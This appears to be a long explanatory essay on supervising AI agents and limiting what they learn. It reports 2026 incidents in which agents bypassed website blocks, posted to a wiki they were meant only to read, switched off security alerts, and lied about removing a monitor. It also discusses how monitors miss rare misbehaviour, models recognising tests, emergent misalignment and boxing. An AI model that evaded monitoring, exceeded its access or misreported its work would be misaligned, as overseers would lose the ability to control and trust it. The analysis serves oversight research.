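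In another of the June cases, a second AI model did check the agent's work. The agent, an internal OpenAI model, had requested data on hospital beds from a government website. When the site blocked the request, the agent found a way around the controls and downloaded 24 years of data. The second model marked some of the agent's answers right and others wrong, but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access.

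The consequences are worse in training, because the grade changes the model. Financiarul cites an essay of 11 September in which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argued that a grader that misses successful cheating rewards it, which makes the same methods more likely next time. He offered this as a hypothesis about the July attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, a missed sign in training also helps cause later misbehaviour. Graders can misbehave too. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI had assigned to automatic checking tried to upload fraudulent reports of evaluation results.

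OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of it previously went unmonitored. Discovery seems much faster where a monitor is running. AI News reports that OpenAI's monitor for agents inside the company reviewed runs within 30 minutes and caught every case employees had reported, as well as others. But employees can report only what they notice, so this result doesn't show how many cases both they and the monitor missed.

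An agent can also interfere with the monitor. On 3 October an OpenAI employee asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to create test tasks from feedback that staff had posted on Slack, and told it not to send any messages about the task. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes how the agent applied this instruction to the automatic alerts for the security team and switched them off. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. This is a worrying change, because none of the 44 incidents in METR's June collection involved an agent effectively disabling its monitoring. OpenAI still discovered both cases, and published them on 20 October.

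### Thousands of posts on a quiet wiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents assigned to look things up on the web began posting on DSEWiki, a German-language site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to the researchers' report, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to ask each other for answers and share what they had found.

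The programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and one agent detected the deletions and made a backup copy for the others. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

So a person had seen the behaviour within nine days. But the moderator had no reason to think it was anything other than spam, and didn't know what anyone had ordered. OpenAI knew what it had ordered but may not yet have known about the wiki. Applying rlsj's test would have required knowing both what was ordered and what happened on the wiki.

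The public learned of the episode from outsiders. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers used the wiki's edit history to recover the pages that the moderator had deleted. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, published its report on 4 September. Accounts of the report give totals between 15,000 and 18,000, depending partly on whether they count edits or posts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to the company.

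The researchers also had to work out what the operator wanted. Von Arx told TechSpot that it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". The guess was sensible, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check an edit history.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Reuters had reported that employees had known about it for weeks. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared. Volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but hadn't tied most of it to any particular company.

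On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, can take longer. The framework is voluntary, and its deadlines start only after someone notices a possible incident, so they would not have shortened the 91 days in the wallet case.

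The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. But the reporting categories in the accompanying Code of Practice cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into either.

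### One bad job in a thousand

Even a monitor that covers every job has trouble with rare events. Suppose that a firm's agents do 10,000 jobs a day and overreach in 10 of them. An automatic check catches 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. That sounds like a good check. Each day it gives

true alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
false alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 999 times as many good jobs as bad ones. The check also misses one bad job a day, or 365 a year.

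The table shows what happens if the firm changes the check or adds a second one just like it. The rows for two checks assume that their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Bad jobs missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1 |
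| Two checks, alarm only if both flag the job | 8.1 | 1 | 89% | 1.9 |
| Two checks, alarm if either flags it | 9.9 | 199 | 5% | 0.1 |

Requiring both checks to agree nearly eliminates the false alarms, but the firm then misses almost twice as many bad jobs. Two checks that run on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second one would change the results less than the table suggests.

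Real monitors can raise alerts much less often than this invented one. Blockchain News reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of agent runs at OpenAI, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. Even with only 10 million runs, that would be one alert per 10,000 runs. The count alone doesn't show whether the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor rarely detects misbehavior.

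Someone then has to review the alarms. At five minutes each, 109 alarms would take about nine hours, and eleven out of twelve would be false. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that a flag shows only that an agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. It advises firms to keep human approval for consequential actions.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading logs is a different task, so these figures may not apply to it. But if the reviewer missed 16% of the 9 real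 alarms, the firm would overlook about 2.4 bad jobs a day instead of 1. The automatic check still helps, because bad jobs make up 8% of the logs it flags, compared with 0.1% of all 10,000.

Asking for approval before each action has a similar problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts in computerised prescribing. Many of these overrides were probably right, since a lot of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

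Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. This could be fatigue or growing trust. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is a reasonable way to supervise if the trouble is visible and develops slowly enough for them to intervene. One user says an agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, which is too fast for someone watching to have saved many of them.

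### Four explanations for one action

A supervisor who finds an action in the log that nobody ordered still has to decide whether it reflects initiative, incompetence, an ambiguous instruction or deliberate disregard of a limit. "Deliberate" here means only that the agent had the limit in the text it was working from, represented it correctly and went past it anyway.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
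|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent did something it took to be useful and had no order against | It reports the action openly, and doesn't repeat it once told not to |
| Incompetence | The agent lacked a fact or a skill | Its reasoning shows the mistake, and it makes similar mistakes when they don't help it finish |
| Ambiguity | The instruction had more than one sensible reading | Competent people also disagree about the instruction, and clearer wording ends the behaviour |
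| Deliberate disregard | The agent went past a limit that it had represented correctly | Its reasoning mentions the limit, it hides the action, and clearer wording makes little difference |

The best evidence of why an agent did something wrong comes from running the job again with one thing changed. If the invoice clerk altered last year's ledger, the operator can set up a copy of the accounts, add the sentence "Do not change closed years" to the instructions and see whether it alters the ledger again. One repeat isn't enough, because a model can act differently each time it runs. The right repair depends on the cause. Better wording fixes an ambiguity but does little about incompetence, and an agent that disregards clear limits needs narrower permissions.

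Several explanations can apply at once. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. Ambiguity could explain an agent using a public website, but it's a poor explanation for an agent inventing several people to pressure a software maintainer.

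One of OpenAI's June cases looks much more like disregard. The agent was working in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate, and its records show that it had registered the ban on web access, but it still used outside services. It kept developing this method after finding another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over, so it can't have been acting only to finish the task.

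The wallet case is harder to classify. The model considered whether it had permission, but settled the question by judging that nobody would be harmed. A human employee might reason the same way about an abandoned umbrella. But the model had no right to decide that for the owner, and its report left out the source of the coins, which makes the innocent explanation less convincing.

The Slack instruction was ambiguous only if read very literally. An employee who is told not to message anyone about a task doesn't normally turn off safety alerts. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*, both of the agents that weakened monitoring had considered keeping the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*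 that the company has no satisfying explanation for this. OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid being monitored.

One way to look for such a tendency is to check whether the mistakes mostly reduce monitoring. Careless misreadings should sometimes increase monitoring and sometimes reduce it. If both were equally likely, the probability that ten misreadings in a row all reduced monitoring would be 1 in 1,024. Published incidents can't provide a fair count, because people don't write incident reports about agents that send the security team too many alerts. A developer would have to run many ambiguous tasks and record every misreading.

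Much of the evidence about disregard comes from the model's written reasoning, and some of it is hard to dismiss. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left notes for their own later use that included "Be transparent only if asked". This kind of evidence may be getting weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning compared with earlier models. Finding no incriminating notes from Astra is therefore less reassuring than finding none from an older model.

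The developer also holds most of the evidence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to roughly the week of the breach. A firm that rents an AI system to process invoices can't expect even that much access to the model's reasoning.

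### Why a clean test proves little

An operator could try to avoid these problems by testing the agent thoroughly before putting it to work. Misbehavior in a test shows that the agent can misbehave, but the operator learns much less from good behavior, partly for simple statistical reasons.

If the clerk's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean tests the operator can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. At 10,000 jobs a day, that still allows up to 30 failures daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests, all of which must resemble the real work.

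*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) warns that the prompts in traditional evaluations can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and then even a very large number of tests may not help.

For example, suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would overreach at work. A sound model always passes the test. An unsound one recognises the test nine times out of ten and behaves well, and otherwise fails. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsound becomes

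(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1%

The test has barely changed the odds that the model is unsound. If an unsound model never recognised the test and always failed it, a pass would have reduced them to zero.

Tests can also be too short. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that some behaviours appear only over time, when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools. For example, OpenAI employees using a model built for very long tasks saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

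Developers can learn from real use instead. In a January 2026 post, OpenAI described having AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then look for something the chatbot had done to cause it. This narrows the search, but it depends on a user noticing the problem and getting annoyed. When an AI system processes invoices overnight, no user is there to react, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the accounts come out wrong.

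### What "weakly plausible" means

In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of how good the experimental evidence for loss of control is. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control. Three of them independently rated each study's evidence about a property for three kinds of validity, and settled differences by majority vote:

- Construct validity: does the study measure the property it claims to measure? A model that gives a false answer may be deceiving someone, or may just be wrong.
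- Content validity: does the study cover the whole property? A model that can copy its files to another computer may still be unable to run there.
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each rating was reasonable, cautionary or insufficient. A single insufficient rating made the evidence speculative. If the ratings were mostly cautionary, the claim was "weakly plausible" when the evidence supported it and "weakly implausible" when the evidence went against it. If they had been mostly reasonable, the claim would have been "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The studies of each property were then combined.

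| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting faults in the scoring used to train it) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | Speculative |
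| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. The verdict isn't an estimate of probability, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues didn't calculate it from the eight properties, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

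External validity was the most widespread weakness, and no study scored highly on it. Better research may not be able to fix this for the most dangerous properties. For example, a realistic demonstration that a model can copy itself across the internet and survive there would require letting it try.

The verdict on situational awareness matters for testing because a model that doesn't understand its situation should have trouble recognising a test. But this result was the most sensitive to the scoring. Stricter scoring changed the verdict to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible", so it would be unwise to trust a clean test result because of it.

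The choice of studies probably makes the risk look larger, because Uuk and colleagues selected them partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. The age of the evidence makes the risk look smaller, because the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025 and so leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The incidents of 2026 happened outside artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, and some involved real websites and real people. They therefore supply some of the realism that the studies lacked, especially about deception. They provide much less evidence about the danger that Uuk and colleagues had in mind, an AI system that seeks power and resists correction. Their review deliberately excludes systems that are merely unpredictable, but for most operators an unpredictable invoice-processing system is the more likely problem.

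## Limiting what a system is taught

An operator may not notice misbehaviour in time, so it would be safer if the system had never learned how to misbehave. rlsj wanted to keep agitators away from robots. The most thorough way to do that would be to start before the robot's first day at work, with the text its developers train it on. The argument for censoring that text has four premises:

1. A system can't use what it never learned.
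2. Developers can identify the dangerous material.
3. Removing that material leaves the system able to do its job.
4. Nothing fills the gap later.

All four are plainly true of a chess engine trained only on chess positions. It can't write a threatening letter, its developers had no such letters to find and remove from the training data, it plays just as well without them, and it couldn't read one during a game. A language model is a harder case because it learns from hundreds of millions of documents on almost every subject, and its tasks require it to read text.

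### How a filter works

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages and other documents. A shorter stage with better-quality text often follows. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A model that has learned to refuse a request still has the knowledge to answer it, and further training can get the model to answer again. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge at all.

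O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe one such filter in detail. They wanted a model that knew little of the biology that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Their filter worked in four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the worrying topics and listed their key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents didn't contain enough of them to need a second look.
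3. A classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the documents that did and estimated how likely each was to contain dangerous knowledge.
4. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold and put others in their place, so that the model still trained on the same amount of text.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took, mainly because the keyword search had already cleared most of the documents.

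In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in the stage after it. With the classifier, they removed only 5.0% in the later stage, so the classifier must have judged nearly half of the keyword search's catch to be harmless (1 − 4.96/9.36 ≈ 47%). A word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless text, such as advice on washing salad, but they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

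### A model that doesn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice exam about the worrying topics. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this exam, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology showed no overall loss.

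The filtered models also still lacked the missing knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, in 10,000 small adjustments of the weights. They withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models with the best safeguards added after training. A little extra training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid the main safeguard the researchers had added after training, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own invoices is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

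O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 adjustments is not many, and that someone able to make 100 could probably make far more. They expect the shortage of good material to be the bigger obstacle. The exam and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless.

The evidence supported the fourth premise much less. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models now did well, because they could read the facts in the abstract even though they had never learned them in training. One of the safeguards added after training stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both the abstracts and further training on the topic.

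O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it himself, so the model may add little to the danger. This is reassuring when a person asks a chatbot for help, but less so when an agent searches the web on its own, since no person needs to read anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work, also warns that a model may find online what its developers kept out of its training.

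### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless document can contain a dangerous sentence, and a model may need very little material to learn from. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French even though its training documents were in English and only a few contained scraps of French.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens from training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In the more thorough of their two methods, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank and left the rest of the document unchanged.

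The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of the filtered models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The token-filtered models performed slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

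Filtering also worked better on larger models than on smaller ones, at least within the range Rathi and Radford tested. They warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. The leading models of 2026 are far larger than any in either study, so neither study can show whether this happens.

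A filter will always miss some examples. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, small increases made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else. The filter may also miss text that teaches a skill without being about the subject the classifier looks for.

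Commercial practice may be less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new language model whose developers filtered out duplicates, pornography and other unsuitable content, and personal data. They left detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

### What would one remove from a clerk?

Biology is a suitable subject to filter because an AI clerk, coder or parcel sorter doesn't need virology. A filter is little help if the operator worries that the invoice clerk will alter last year's ledger entries. The clerk would do so with the same knowledge it uses to record this year's payments, and no document on the web teaches only the forbidden use. Likewise, the agent that emptied Bruno Lemos's database did so with an ordinary cleanup, and a good coding agent needs to be able to clean up after a test.

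So the third premise holds only when the dangerous knowledge lies outside the job. Filtering is mainly a defence against misuse, in which a person wants something from the model that its ordinary work doesn't require. Most of the overreach seen in 2025 and 2026 needed only skills the agents had been given for their work.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents, but rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests needs no special facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. They suggest that this distinction explains why filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to talk into bad behaviour in earlier research. A model may need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and resist it. This is still speculation,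 but the experiments on text about AI fit it quite well.

### Stories about bad machines

rlsj's agitator dealt in contrary ideas and not in virology. The closest thing in a training set is the large body of writing in which machines deceive people, grab power and refuse to be switched off. It includes novels, films, and a good many papers by AI safety researchers. If a model learns from this how an AI behaves, the warnings could help to bring about what they warn of.

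Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most writing about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, about 9% of the documents in total. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which behave badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text.

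The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options. The worse option, such as keeping itself running or making its successor loyal to itself, was always tempting. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the worse option.

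| What the model read | Questions that the invented documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Censorship helped, which supports rlsj's position. But adding good examples helped far more, and in a further test, combining the two did about as well as the good examples alone. Many of the good stories show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, so the best-behaved model was trained on plenty of contrary ideas, along with answers to them.

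The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker than the 51% suggests. Random choice between two options would pick the worse one half the time, and the model that read ordinary text was already close to that. Millions of stories about wicked machines raised the rate by only six points, and the change didn't spread to the held-back questions at all. Each version was so expensive to train that the researchers trained it only once, so the six-point gap might partly be chance, though the drop to 9% is much too large to be.

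All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the worse option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model's earlier training included a lot of it.

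The good stories can be added late. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the training before post-training, the finished model chose the worse option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories ran throughout. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

These results come from short quizzes, though, and the models were too weak to work as agents. A model that picks the honest option in a quiz might still bypass a website's block to finish a task, particularly if nothing in the task resembles a story about AI.

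### A narrow lesson with broad effects

If filtering a broad education is difficult, narrow training at the end is not a reliable alternative, because it can change how a model behaves outside the task it is trained on. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called "emergent misalignment", in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other things.

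The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour, and it is still high given that the training was about code.

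The most revealing control kept the faulty code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both cases, but the apparent reason for writing it differed. A filter that checked only the code couldn't have distinguished the harmful training examples from the harmless ones.

OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous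 ones, so people checking training data by eye could miss the more harmful errors.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They split its internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns, called features, and compared them before and after the fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", stood out. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. On this account, the model already has a general pattern for bad characters from pretraining, and the fine-tuning makes it more active everywhere.

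In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four other models back to web text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These features may therefore come from the training data. But removing every villain from that data would mean discarding most novels and much historical writing.

Nadaf's experiments on a smaller model, with 14 billion weights, support part of this explanation. He found a pattern associated with reckless characters before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout a fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow lesson. Much of the explanation depends on the security-course control, which didn't reduce misaligned answers in his model. The versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8%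 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the course material. If the model was inferring the author's motives from the text, it didn't do so reliably enough to affect its answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It also cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. If so, a developer who wants to confine a lesson to one subject has to work against the model's tendency to generalize it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task and otherwise stayed well behaved, but they found no strong example.

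The effect is also easy to weaken. Wang and colleagues reversed it completely with 200 good examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues also found that text written by real people, rather than made up for the experiment, caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

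A firm that fine-tunes a model for clerical work on honest records probably has little to fear, but it has to know that the records are honest. If they come from a bookkeeper who padded the bills for ten years, the model may learn dishonesty along with bookkeeping. In Wang and colleagues' work, the case closest to ordinary business is a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it didn't start recommending crimes, which a supervisor would spot more easily.

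### Carving a specialist out of a generalist

Fine-tuning trains a model for a new task without removing what it learned before. A coding assistant can still answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether one could build a capable specialist model without this unrelated knowledge, either by training it only on its own subject or by cutting down a general model.

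The test of the first approach used puzzles about switches. Given a row of 64 switches, a network must determine whether the number turned on within a certain group is odd or even. Four small puzzles each cover a different group of four switches, and one large puzzle covers all sixteen of those switches. Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the large one. None of the 40 networks trained only on the large puzzle learned it, even after two billion examples.

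The small puzzles help because their answers can be combined to solve the large one. Suppose the four groups have 3, 2, 1 and 4 switches on. The small answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two of them are odd, and two is even, so the total must be even, and it's 10. A network that can already solve the small puzzles has to combine only four answers instead of sixteen switches.

If real jobs are like this, an AI worker with a narrow job may need broad training, which would help to answer rlsj's old question about whether modest workers can do without general intelligence. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars, unlike language models, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Invoice processing is probably somewhere in between, because matching numbers is simple but an email from an annoyed supplier could be about anything.

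The second approach, cutting down a general model, would be easy if each skill had its own place in the network. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of switch puzzles, then removed the parts that mattered least to one family. Often the networks could still solve the other family to some extent, and a little extra training partly restored that skill. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random numbers each network had started from. Additional training that penalised unnecessary connections did separate them, and afterwards the unwanted skill was gone and didn't come back.

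The results were less clear with a real language model. The researchers removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to make it specialise in Python code, then trained it a little more to repair the damage. This took less data than training a specialist from scratch. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model's Python ability was not confined to distinct parts of the network.

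Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether the smaller model had lost its other skills, so it may be a narrow system or just a smaller general one. They also leave open whether a model's generality comes from many separate skills or from a single method used for everything. If the skills are separate, one could in principle extract the useful ones, but a single method could make it very hard to build a strong specialist that lacks general abilities.

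### Where each premise holds

The table compares a system built to do only a narrow task, such as a chess engine or a simple sorting robot, with a general language model that has only been assigned a narrow task, such as the invoice clerk.

| Premise | Narrow by construction | Narrow by assignment |
|---|---|---|
| It can't use what it never learned | Yes | Largely true of specialised facts; not of bad tendencies, which need no special facts |
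| Developers can identify the dangerous material | They don't need to, since they choose what goes in | Roughly, for a well-defined subject; not when the harm lies in the purpose of a text |
| Removing it leaves the job skill intact | Yes, if the job can be learned from its own data alone | Yes for knowledge outside the job; no for skills that the job itself uses |
| Nothing fills the gap later | Yes, unless somebody retrains it | No, if it can read documents or search the web |

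The two kinds of system differ most on the last premise. A sorting robot that has never learned to read can't use text to learn what it wasn't taught while it works, but the clerk reads all day as part of its job.

The difference on the second premise also matters in practice. Developers of a chess engine only have to add chess, while developers of a general model start with material on almost every subject and try to remove some of it, so anything they overlook stays in. A driverless taxi is closer to the chess engine, because its developers can train it on roads and leave out chemistry. But they can't leave out pedestrians, and people mainly worry that the taxi will hit one.

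The firm that uses the clerk usually can't choose its training text, because the clerk runs on a closed model and the company that built the model makes those choices. The firm can't easily check them either. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at the developers who said they filtered their training data for harmful content, and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they knew the filter had worked.

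## Limiting what a system is told while it works

A firm that can't choose what its clerk learned in training can still decide what reaches the clerk at work. It can withhold facts the job doesn't need and try to make the clerk ignore orders from anyone except its operator. It can also keep the clerk to familiar conditions and hand unusual cases to a person. rlsj's "censorship for robots" could mean any of these, though keeping agitators out comes closest to making the clerk ignore orders from anyone else.

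### Boxing and stunting

Bostrom discusses withholding facts in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher John Danaher summarised for IEET, an institute for technology and ethics. The chapter also covers "boxing", which means reducing a machine's contact with the world. A physical box leaves the machine few ways to act. It might include a metal cage to block radio waves, which a machine could conceivably produce by moving electrons in its own processor. An informational box restricts what information flows in and out. In the extreme case, people type questions and the machine can answer only yes or no.

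Bostrom worries mainly that a clever machine kept in a box might talk the people outside into letting it out. He also doubts that anyone can isolate a machine perfectly while still using it.

"Stunting" means giving the machine slow hardware, little memory or limited data. One version would let it process only facts about a single field, such as peptide chemistry. Bostrom argues that too much stunting leaves the machine as unintelligent as ordinary software, while with too little it may overcome the limits. He adds that the machine may infer far more from a narrow set of data than the data's owners realise.

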